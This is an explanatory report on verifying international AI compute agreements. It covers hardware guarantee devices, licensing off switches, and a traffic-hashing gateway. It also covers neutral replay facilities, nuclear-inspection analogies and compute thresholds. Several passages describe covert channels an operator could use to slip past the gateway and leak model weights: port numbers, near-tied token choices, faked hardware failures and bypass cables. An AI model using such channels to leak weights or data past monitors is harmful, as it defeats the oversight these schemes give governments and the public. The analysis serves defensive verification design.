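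As a precaution against such weaknesses, some blocks could work without cryptography. The authority and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each permit would have to include 50 that the block had chosen at random. After about 100 permits, which Petrie expects to last five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret. To forge a permit, they would still have to guess about 25 bits, and trying all 2²⁵ combinations at one per second would take about a year.

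Ansari points out that embedded blocks are more secure because there are many of them but have no protective case, while a flexHEG is easier to seal but has a single point of failure. The two designs also differ in what they reveal. Embedded blocks don't inspect code or data. The authority learns only that a chip needs another permit and, because each permit covers a set amount of work, roughly how busy the chip is. Embedded blocks expose less about the workload than most monitoring systems proposed for compute governance, but whoever holds the signing keys can shut down every chip.

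### Reporting and stopping

Offline licensing and embedded blocks are designed to stop chips, whereas a flexHEG can either stop them or only report on their use. A flexHEG that only reports can prove that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, but cannot prevent a larger one. The owner decides whether to share the proof, although a government could require it. A binding commitment falls between reporting and stopping. The owner locks the chips into a rule for a fixed period, and others can verify that the lock is in place.

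Enforcing devices differ in how much discretion they give the authority. A fixed compute limit applies to everyone, so it is difficult to use against one company. If devices need a licence that expires, the authority can refuse to renew a particular owner's licence. Such a licence is also the only reliable remote off switch, because owners control what reaches their chips and could block a shutdown message, but they can't forge the authority's signature on a new licence.

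Nvidia's warning about kill switches therefore applies most strongly to licences. Petrie lists as one threat an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys, which would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to use the keys together, and issuing licences that last for days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. These precautions would help, but an outage that outlasted the licences would still stop every chip.

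*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives several replies to the fear of abuse. A device that only reports gives states no new coercive power. If rules need approval from several major states, no single one can easily use them for its own ends. Governments that come to see AI as as dangerous as nuclear weapons will probably impose some oversight anyway, and flexHEGs could make it more private. The first reply is convincing for devices on which no one can force an update, but it is weaker if a software change could make the same hardware start blocking work.

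The study also proposes a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that would remain available even without a licence. It could include work on small clusters and running models the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a trade dispute. But if users can always fall back on the baseline, nobody can reliably force them to fix a loophole in it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) similarly recommends that a chip lose some capabilities, rather than shut down, if it misses a compliance check. A milder penalty makes accidents less damaging, although an authority could still use it to pressure an owner.

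*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), makes a commercial argument for the technology. It compares the technology to the odometer, which let sellers prove a used car's mileage. AI companies could likewise prove how they had trained a model, and governments might allow more chip exports if they could check how buyers used the chips. The comparison covers only part of what IFP wants, because an odometer only reports, while IFP also wants hardware that can enforce compute limits and disable a chip after tampering.

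### Unsolved engineering problems

Ansari says that published work has not addressed the performance overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate for the encryption part. If an H100 did the encryption itself, it would use about 0.5 per cent of its computing power to protect its traffic to the wider network, about 3 per cent to protect the fast links to nearby chips, and about 11 per cent to protect its memory traffic. These figures leave out the overhead of checking the work and any delay to the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that companies might accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in costs in normal circumstances and 5 per cent if regulation required it. Encryption at the network card fits within those limits, but encryption of all memory traffic does not.

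The guarantee processor also needs a way to confirm what the AI chip did. Petrie and Aarne would prefer the developer's software to declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the operations and compares the results. They would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Each chip might produce only 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, but 100,000 chips would then produce a gigabyte per second, too much for every device to keep a full copy for long. The guarantee processors would therefore have to divide the analysis among themselves. The method still needs a lot of research.

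Sealing the hardware creates practical problems too. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the case without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Hardware also fails often. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians regularly open cases for repairs, an owner can disguise tampering as maintenance. Sealing more chips into each case and leaving failed ones inside would reduce the number of repair visits, but the operator would have to buy spares.

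Even the strongest existing cases may not be secure enough for a treaty. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken those models, but researchers had broken an older IBM device of the same kind. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best cases available, though they can't say what it would cost per device. The cost matters because a state would have to open thousands of cases to train a frontier model secretly.

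### Prototypes

Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, so that flexHEGs could go into the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced $4.1 million for research, about a seventh of the $30 million that IFP thinks a mature prototype would require. The largest awards went to the engineering companies Amodo Design and Earendil.

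By April 2025 there was one flexHEG prototype, which took detailed measurements of a chip's power use. It tested a way of gathering evidence but was far from a complete system. A year later, Ansari still classified both flexHEGs and embedded off switches as needing research and development, and cited Barnett and colleagues' assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes. Work on individual parts has continued. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists Petrie's proposal for small monitoring chips in the memory and Happel's for tamper-proof cases.

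Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what may be the most complete test under way. The 18-month project uses a reprogrammable control module that starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs its power readings. A programmable network card monitors and restricts traffic, and trusted execution environments attest to the software and the model. One group builds the system and another tries to break it. Lucid Computing says this kind of adversarial testing is among the least developed parts of the field.

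*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by one of the flexHEG study's authors, proposes a less ambitious design that avoids sealing every chip. It would extend existing attestation features to a whole data centre and add tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders could check. Operators could use much of the hardware they already have, but a foreign verifier would again have to trust the chip manufacturer's keys.

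## Recording a data centre's traffic and checking it in a shared facility

A verifier who can't trust a data centre's chips can instead monitor the cables that connect them to the outside world. A secretly trained model is of limited use if neither it nor its answers can leave the data centre unnoticed. Harack and colleagues call a boundary that records everything crossing it a digital perimeter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for one. Its "Secure Gateway Device" would keep a fingerprint of every message, and the verifier could later ask the operator to account for any of them. The device would work with existing chips, including those from a manufacturer the verifier distrusts.

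### A packet's path through the gateway

Networks carry data in small units called packets. When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the packets reach the data centre encrypted, and a server at the entrance decrypts them. The gateway sits just behind that server and treats traffic in both directions in the same way:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header (its addressing information) that a sender could choose freely.
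2. It holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. It calculates a single hash of the contents of a group of packets.
4. It sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fibre, while the packets continue to the chips or the customer. The prover stores the full contents.

The hash covers only the contents, so without the first two steps an operator could hide a message in the headers or the timing. For example, the computer that opens a connection can choose the connection's port number. If port 5000 means zero and port 5001 means one, 1,000 connections per second can carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces the chosen number with a random one and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program.

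The random numbers have to be unpredictable, or an attacker could hijack connections. But if one side chose them, it could hide messages in them. The prover and the verifier therefore generate them together. Each commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two by writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover chose 1011 and the verifier chose 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number. They prepare the numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait.

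### Letting each side watch the other's equipment

The processor that calculates the hashes belongs to the verifier and reads everything, so the prover needs to know that the processor isn't also sending out customers' conversations. A passive optical splitter on the fibre to the verifier gives the prover a copy of whatever leaves. The splitter is a glass component that divides a beam of light into two copies, and it has no software or circuits for anyone to corrupt. The prover has the same packets as the processor and knows the hashing method, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the fibre carries only the hashes.

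The verifier's processor could still send a hidden message by varying the timing of the hashes. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a second device, which belongs to the prover and releases them at regular intervals. The prover could use this device to substitute false hashes, so another splitter lets the verifier check the device's output. Both sides can also inspect the cleaned packets to confirm that the gateway used the agreed random numbers.

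Each processor therefore has to be trusted by only one side, a significant advantage over a flexHEG, whose guarantee processor both sides have to trust. The two sides could even avoid relying on the same hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a warhead-tracking protocol that combines hash functions so that each country can rely on one it trusts.

The verifier sees only the hashes and their arrival times. It can't calculate the original data from a hash, but it can guess the data, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities, and the verifier could prepare a table of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, working for a month at the speed of a Bitcoin miner, could identify any plausible text shorter than about seven tokens.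 They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together. The number of hashes would probably still show how busy the service was, which competitors would like to know.

### How many records to check

Repeating all of a data centre's work would take a second data centre of similar size, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, then

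chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The reasoning is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the chance of catching at least one is about 96 per cent. The result is the same for a million records as for a trillion. Finding misreporting of 0.01 per cent with the same confidence would take about 32,000 checks.

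Under the formula, sampling is much better at detecting habitual cheating than a single large leak. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips might send out as much as 1,260 petabytes a year. If the operator once sent a secret 1-terabyte model in place of ordinary answers, fewer than one record in a million would be false. The same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of finding a false record, and a 90 per cent chance would require 2.9 million checks. A verifier worried about theft would also need a less demanding test that could scan far more records for anything that didn't look like an ordinary answer.

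Here too, the prover must commit to all its records before learning which ones the verifier will check. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking contractors who adapt language models for customers, follows this order. The full design takes its random numbers from a public source, but the version its developers tested generated them locally.

### Replaying the work in a neutral data centre

When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover has to produce data that match it and show that the declared model generated them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the first two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover sends both questions and both answers to a checking facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches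 the old one, the record is genuine. After enough matches, the verifier can conclude that the cluster had little time left for undeclared work.

A genuine record may still describe forbidden work, so the facility then tests whether the model and data comply with the agreement. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes an audit for private models that also checks the records first. The audit compares hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored data, then repeats the computation in a trusted execution environment.

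Harack and colleagues propose that rival states build and guard the checking facility together, preferably in a neutral country. Nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed, and each might reserve the right to wipe the computers if someone attacked the building. The prover would bring its data and the verifier its tests, which may also be secret. Both would learn the verdict, and the facility would then delete the data. Facilities in several countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening closure.

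Some questions may need human judgement. Harack points out that both sides can inspect a program to make sure it keeps none of the data, but they can't do this with a person. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine the data inside the facility and send out a single bit for each judgement, indicating compliance or non-compliance. They mention signalling with flags that observers could see from far outside. The assessors might afterwards have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. In extreme cases, they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

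The prover keeps control of its own data centre, so an unfavourable verdict doesn't stop its chips. But Harack and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the prover's hardware encrypts each new model with keys from both sides. The prover can't use the model until it passes and the verifier hands over its key. This gives the prover a strong reason to cooperate, but it has some of the dangers of a licence that the verifier can refuse to renew, because the verifier could withhold an expensive model for political reasons.

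Harack and colleagues think construction of the shared facility could start immediately, but they acknowledge that its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The facility would contain both states' secrets, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

### What nuclear inspectors have learned

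Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a country promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a real warhead. An information barrier takes the sensitive measurements automatically but displays only whether the object passes. Both sides have to trust the instrument. The host country fears it will leak the measurements, while the inspectors fear the host has rigged it to pass a fake.

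In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain that modern electronics can contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. They built an instrument from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to inspect. It counts the neutrons that pass through an object during agreed intervals and shows the total on a row of lights. The raw signal, which might reveal the object's design, reaches only 15 of the parts. In a test, the instrument clearly distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

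They also describe a way to check the instruments. The inspectors supply several copies, and the host takes apart all but two, which it uses for the inspection. With *n* copies, the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected is at most 2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, avoid measuring the secret. Their detectors form bubbles when neutrons hit them. For example, if a detector would form 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it but only 500 behind a genuine warhead, the host secretly exposes it to neutrons beforehand until it has 700 bubbles. Testing a genuine warhead then adds 500 and brings the total to 1,200, which the inspectors could have predicted without seeing a warhead. A fake that let more neutrons through might bring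 the total to 1,500.

The host could try to prepare detectors that matched a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which detectors to use on the inspected objects and which to use on a reference warhead, such as one taken from active service. In an example with ten objects, cheating would succeed 19 per cent of the time, and repeating the test would lower that rate. The prototype compared blocks of aluminium and steel. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that any such comparison depends on the reference being a real warhead.

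Like the 500-part instrument, optical splitters replace complicated electronics with something simple enough to check. But replaying AI work requires powerful chips, which are hard to trust because nobody can fully inspect them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the computers, so that it can trust the result, while the prover controls the room and everything that leaves it. However, if the verifier's chips differed from the prover's, the replay might not match exactly. Imitating the prover's chips in software would avoid this, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it might cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chips themselves.

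The nuclear methods are also politically untested. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, limited deployed long-range weapons but did not cover warheads in storage.

### What could still get past the gateway

As with Shavit's retraining checks, a replay may not match the original exactly, because the way chips round numbers can change with the type of chip, the software or the number of requests processed together. A verifier who demanded a perfect match would accuse honest operators, but any tolerance leaves room for hidden messages. For instance, when two words are almost equally likely, the operator could choose between them to send a signal.

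Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token this way. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Checking more records would not help, because every altered answer would fall within the tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about multi-step AI tasks whose results vary. *OVIG* warns that cheats can also exploit training checks that compare only the end of each replayed stretch, so its method compares the individual updates to the model.

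The best remedy is to make the results repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that this is already possible for inference if the chips, software and grouping of requests stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes inference repeatable for a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed. The prover would have to record how it grouped the requests, and the facility would need either identical chips or software that imitated them exactly.

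Even with perfect replay, an operator could send very short messages by faking a hardware failure and using the point where an answer breaks off as a code. At a normal failure rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day this way. Sending out a model would take far too long, but a stolen encryption key could be sent in a day. The design also does not limit hidden instructions going in, because customers' questions can contain almost anything. The verifier therefore still needs power meters or another form of compute accounting to detect secret work that produces a small result.

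The gateway must also be the only way for information to leave the data centre. An operator could bypass it by sending information through a hidden cable, a radio transmitter, the power lines or even changes in temperature. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to physical monitoring. Harack and colleagues suggest cameras and other sensors that would detect tampering with the equipment but couldn't read the computation. Inspectors would still need to enter the building when the system was installed and probably whenever the operator changed the hardware.

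Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme alone can't verify AI systems that use the internet or other outside tools. This is a serious limitation, because AI agents often rely on such tools. Websites change, so a replay might receive different information, and each exchange with an outside site could be used to move data in or out.

Storing the 1,260 petabytes of data would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes of storage if it kept a hash of every packet, though hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce this to 2 petabytes. The design protects the prover's secrets from a foreign government, but it could leave the prover's customers with less privacy than before, because the prover would have to keep their conversations for as long as the agreement required, even if it would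 otherwise have deleted them. The verifier couldn't read the conversations, but hackers might steal them and a domestic court might order the company to hand them over.

Nobody has yet built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Specialised network equipment already works at that speed, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades. It will be harder to make the whole system withstand security experts' attempts to get around it.

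### Undeclared sites and the six layers

A gateway can't detect work at a data centre unknown to the verifier. Satellites may miss a site underground or underwater, and a developer could split a training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, as Shavit's registry would, instead of searching for secret buildings.

Baker and colleagues combine network taps with five other sources of evidence. They call all six "layers" because a complete version of each could verify an agreement largely on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

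| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings to compare with declared work | Estimates are imprecise, and operators may forge the declared work |
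| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in staff accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues would put taps inside the cluster, where they could detect secret work as it happened, before the results left. The main difficulty is the amount of data. A tap on one server might have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, more than Cankaya and colleagues' high estimate of 40 gigabytes per second for everything leaving a 100,000-chip data centre. Internal taps could therefore store only a random sample. Taps on the links between individual chips would capture more, but those links are even faster and often use proprietary technology.

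Harack and colleagues suggest using chip attestation and network records in parallel. Both would produce commitments for the neutral facility to check, but they would depend on different hardware. An operator who forged a chip's signature would still have to explain why the network record didn't match.

The three layers that rely on people are the closest to being ready, and they can also help find undeclared sites. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Keeping a large project secret would be difficult if many of its staff could safely report it, though AI may reduce the number of staff a project needs. These layers also pose privacy risks, because an interview about a secret data centre can easily turn to trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to agreed subjects. They decline to recommend developing better lie detectors,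 which would make interviews more reliable but which governments could abuse.

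## Limiting the rules to the largest clusters

A compute threshold exempts smaller clusters from verification altogether, whereas attestation, sealed processors and traffic records only limit what a verifier learns about a computer. If a rule covers only clusters of at least 100,000 chips, a hospital with 50 chips has nothing to declare, so there are no records about it to leak. This protection requires no cryptography or trust in a chipmaker, which helps explain why Sastry and colleagues list it first among their guardrails.

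The protection is rarely complete, however, because an authority looking for secret clusters has to do some monitoring of people below the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing capacity. A researcher who bought two H100s could use them without telling anyone what for, but a government might still record the sale.

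### Where the lines are

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It also covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and, as Ansari notes, network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

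The US threshold for clusters is 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough if officials counted 8-bit operations. The number of chips needed also falls with each generation. About 44,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would reach the threshold with 16-bit numbers.

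California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow in January 2027, according to KPMG. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three states place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers mainly have to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Meeting these duties reveals far less than a record of what a cluster computed would.

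MIRI's draft is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². To get approval, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and get written agreement from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose that limit partly because very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

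Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes thresholds between these extremes in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. Developers would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and no run could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Clusters with fast internal links that can perform more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission to keep computing.

No public register shows how many owners each threshold covers, but rough estimates are possible. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. At three models per developer, that would be about ten developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which suggests a few dozen developers at most today.

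*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a world total of 20.2 million AI chips. Owners outside the five largest held 29 per cent at the end of 2025. If that share was equivalent to about 6 million H100s, it could have filled at most 60 clusters of 100,000, and much of it was in smaller clusters. The total has grown since then, but the number of owners above the US threshold is probably still in the tens.

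The number of clusters above MIRI's limit is harder to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of all kinds draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many contain few or no AI chips, but a cluster just above MIRI's limit needs only about a sixth of 0.1 megawatts.

| Rule or proposal | Line | Rough number above it today |
|---|---|---|
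| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A few dozen developers at most |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | About ten developers |
| Revoked US order | 10²⁶ operations, or clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | About ten developers and tens of cluster owners |
| Aguirre's proposal | Registration above 10²⁵ FLOP and permission for clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Hundreds of cluster owners, perhaps a few thousand |
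| MIRI's draft | Approval above 10²² FLOP and monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | Thousands of cluster owners, perhaps tens of thousands |

### Doing the same with less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The usual estimate is a threefold reduction each year, though *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from 3 to 60. If a model needs a certain amount of compute today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

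compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the same model would need less than 3 × 10²² in two years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip improvements also provide about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Combined with the threefold reduction, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $7 million in two years.

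Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A threshold based on the average rate of progress could therefore suddenly become obsolete.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Better methods help the largest companies too, so whoever has the most compute may still have the most capable models. As Scher and Thiergart point out, a rule aimed at the best current models may need to cover only the largest users of compute. But if the aim is to stop any model from helping to build a biological weapon, a small developer whose model gains that ability five years after the largest companies' models is still a problem.

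Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that this progress has mostly favoured large training runs. In the paper's deliberately extreme example, a model's ability equals the quality of the algorithm multiplied by the compute, but quality stops helping once it exceeds the compute. With 10 units of compute, improving the algorithm from 5 to 10 doubles the model's ability from 50 to 100, and further improvements add nothing. If real progress worked similarly, a fixed threshold would remain effective for longer. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. If a treaty banned those, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

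### Compute spent on running models

Training compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found none that attached a duty to inference. Yet a model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more compute per answer. The second model would fall below both the EU and US state thresholds.

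This kind of computing is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A limit on cluster size covers both training and inference, since the same chips can do either. Aguirre would also cap the compute used to run a model, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But overseeing inference intrudes more on privacy, because inference processes customers' questions and documents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive, which is one reason they want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model. If such a model were public and small enough, it might run on a laptop, where no cluster limit would apply.

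### Training spread over many sites

Rules limited to the largest clusters reliably cover large training runs only if those runs need large clusters. They usually do, because the chips exchange data constantly over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data, so the groups can be in different buildings or cities.

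In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, tested whether a well-funded developer could use these methods to get around the cluster limit MIRI had proposed. The study used a simulator based on published experiments. Each site had at most the computing speed of 16 H100s, the sites communicated over ordinary internet connections, and the developer had up to two years. Few developers would train for that long today, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake them. A treaty that slowed progress would make such long runs more worthwhile.

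The simulator adds up the operations that all the chips perform and then makes two deductions:

useful compute = total operations × efficiency × model fit

Efficiency accounts for what the run loses because the sites work separately and exchange less data. Model fit accounts for the limited memory at each site, which can force the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is worthwhile.

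After the efficiency deduction, Rahman estimates that exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP would require $1.6 million of hardware, exceeding 10²⁵ would require $31 million (about three times the cost of using a single cluster), and exceeding 10²⁶ would require $3.8 billion. After also deducting for model fit, the $31 million project would produce a model only as good as one from about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, and the $3.8 billion project would match about 2 × 10²⁵. These figures are hard to reconcile with Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as the current frontier, since Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

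The estimates are also less certain for larger runs. The largest real example Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. The simulator assumes that the developer has all the training data it needs, and the cost estimates leave out staff and electricity. The result for 10²⁴ FLOP requires only a small extrapolation, so it is a serious problem for MIRI's draft. The problem is much less serious for transparency laws, because California's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation and a developer would have little reason to spend $3.8 billion to avoid publishing a safety plan.

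Rahman's review of countermeasures is partly good news for privacy, because it argues against two of the most intrusive options. Monitoring internet traffic would detect very little, and capping everyone's bandwidth would place an extreme burden on the public while doing little to stop a state. Rahman instead recommends whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections, a chip register with location checks, and a limit on each site's memory as well as its speed. The memory limit, which MIRI's draft now includes, would raise the cost of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP by about half without affecting ordinary research workstations or single eight-chip servers.

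The register is a more intrusive remedy. Rahman rates its burden on everyone else as low, but it would have to include chips in clusters below the size threshold, because a distributed run would use those. Small owners still wouldn't have to reveal their work, but the authorities would know who they were and roughly where they kept their chips.

### A fixed line or a falling one

Over time, a fixed compute threshold starts to miss efficient new models that can do what only the largest could do before. It also covers more models every year as training budgets grow. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then.

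Lowering the line restores its coverage of dangerous models but puts more people under the rules. If the US cluster line fell threefold each year, it would drop from 100,000 chips to about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. It would reach MIRI's limit of 16 chips in about eight years, or in just over two years if it fell sixtyfold each year. If MIRI's limit also fell threefold each year, it would be below one H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues say that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and that monitoring them is "certainly not morally desirable".

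A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (enough for 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. To find such small clusters, a government would have to rely much more on sales records, informants and searches. At some point, lowering the threshold further would require much more surveillance for little extra assurance.

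MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient. If this worked, the cluster limit could stay at 16 H100s instead of falling. But governments would then have to check on scientists as well as computers, through interviews and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. These people would lose more privacy than the owner of a monitored cluster, because governments would be interested in their ideas.

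### Ways to move the line

Regular reviews are the simplest way to keep a threshold up to date. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold, but Ansari points out that the law contains no formula for doing so. Ansari also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. New York has assigned a new office in its financial regulator to update the definitions in the state's law, according to KPMG.

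Reviews can correct a threshold that is too strict or too loose, but they also give the reviewer the power to extend the rule to more people. MIRI's draft limits that power. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore stop the other from permanently lowering a threshold, but this veto would also make it difficult to raise one that had proved too strict.

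A threshold could instead move automatically with the compute used in the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold at one-tenth of that amount would cover a roughly stable number of models, about 15 each year. Regulators would have a predictable workload, and smaller developers would know that the rule was unlikely to apply to them.

The drawback of a moving threshold is that it tracks the size of the largest training run rather than the danger models pose. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold was a tenth of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and the rule could stop covering most of the company's rivals, although their models would be no safer than before. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep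 secret.

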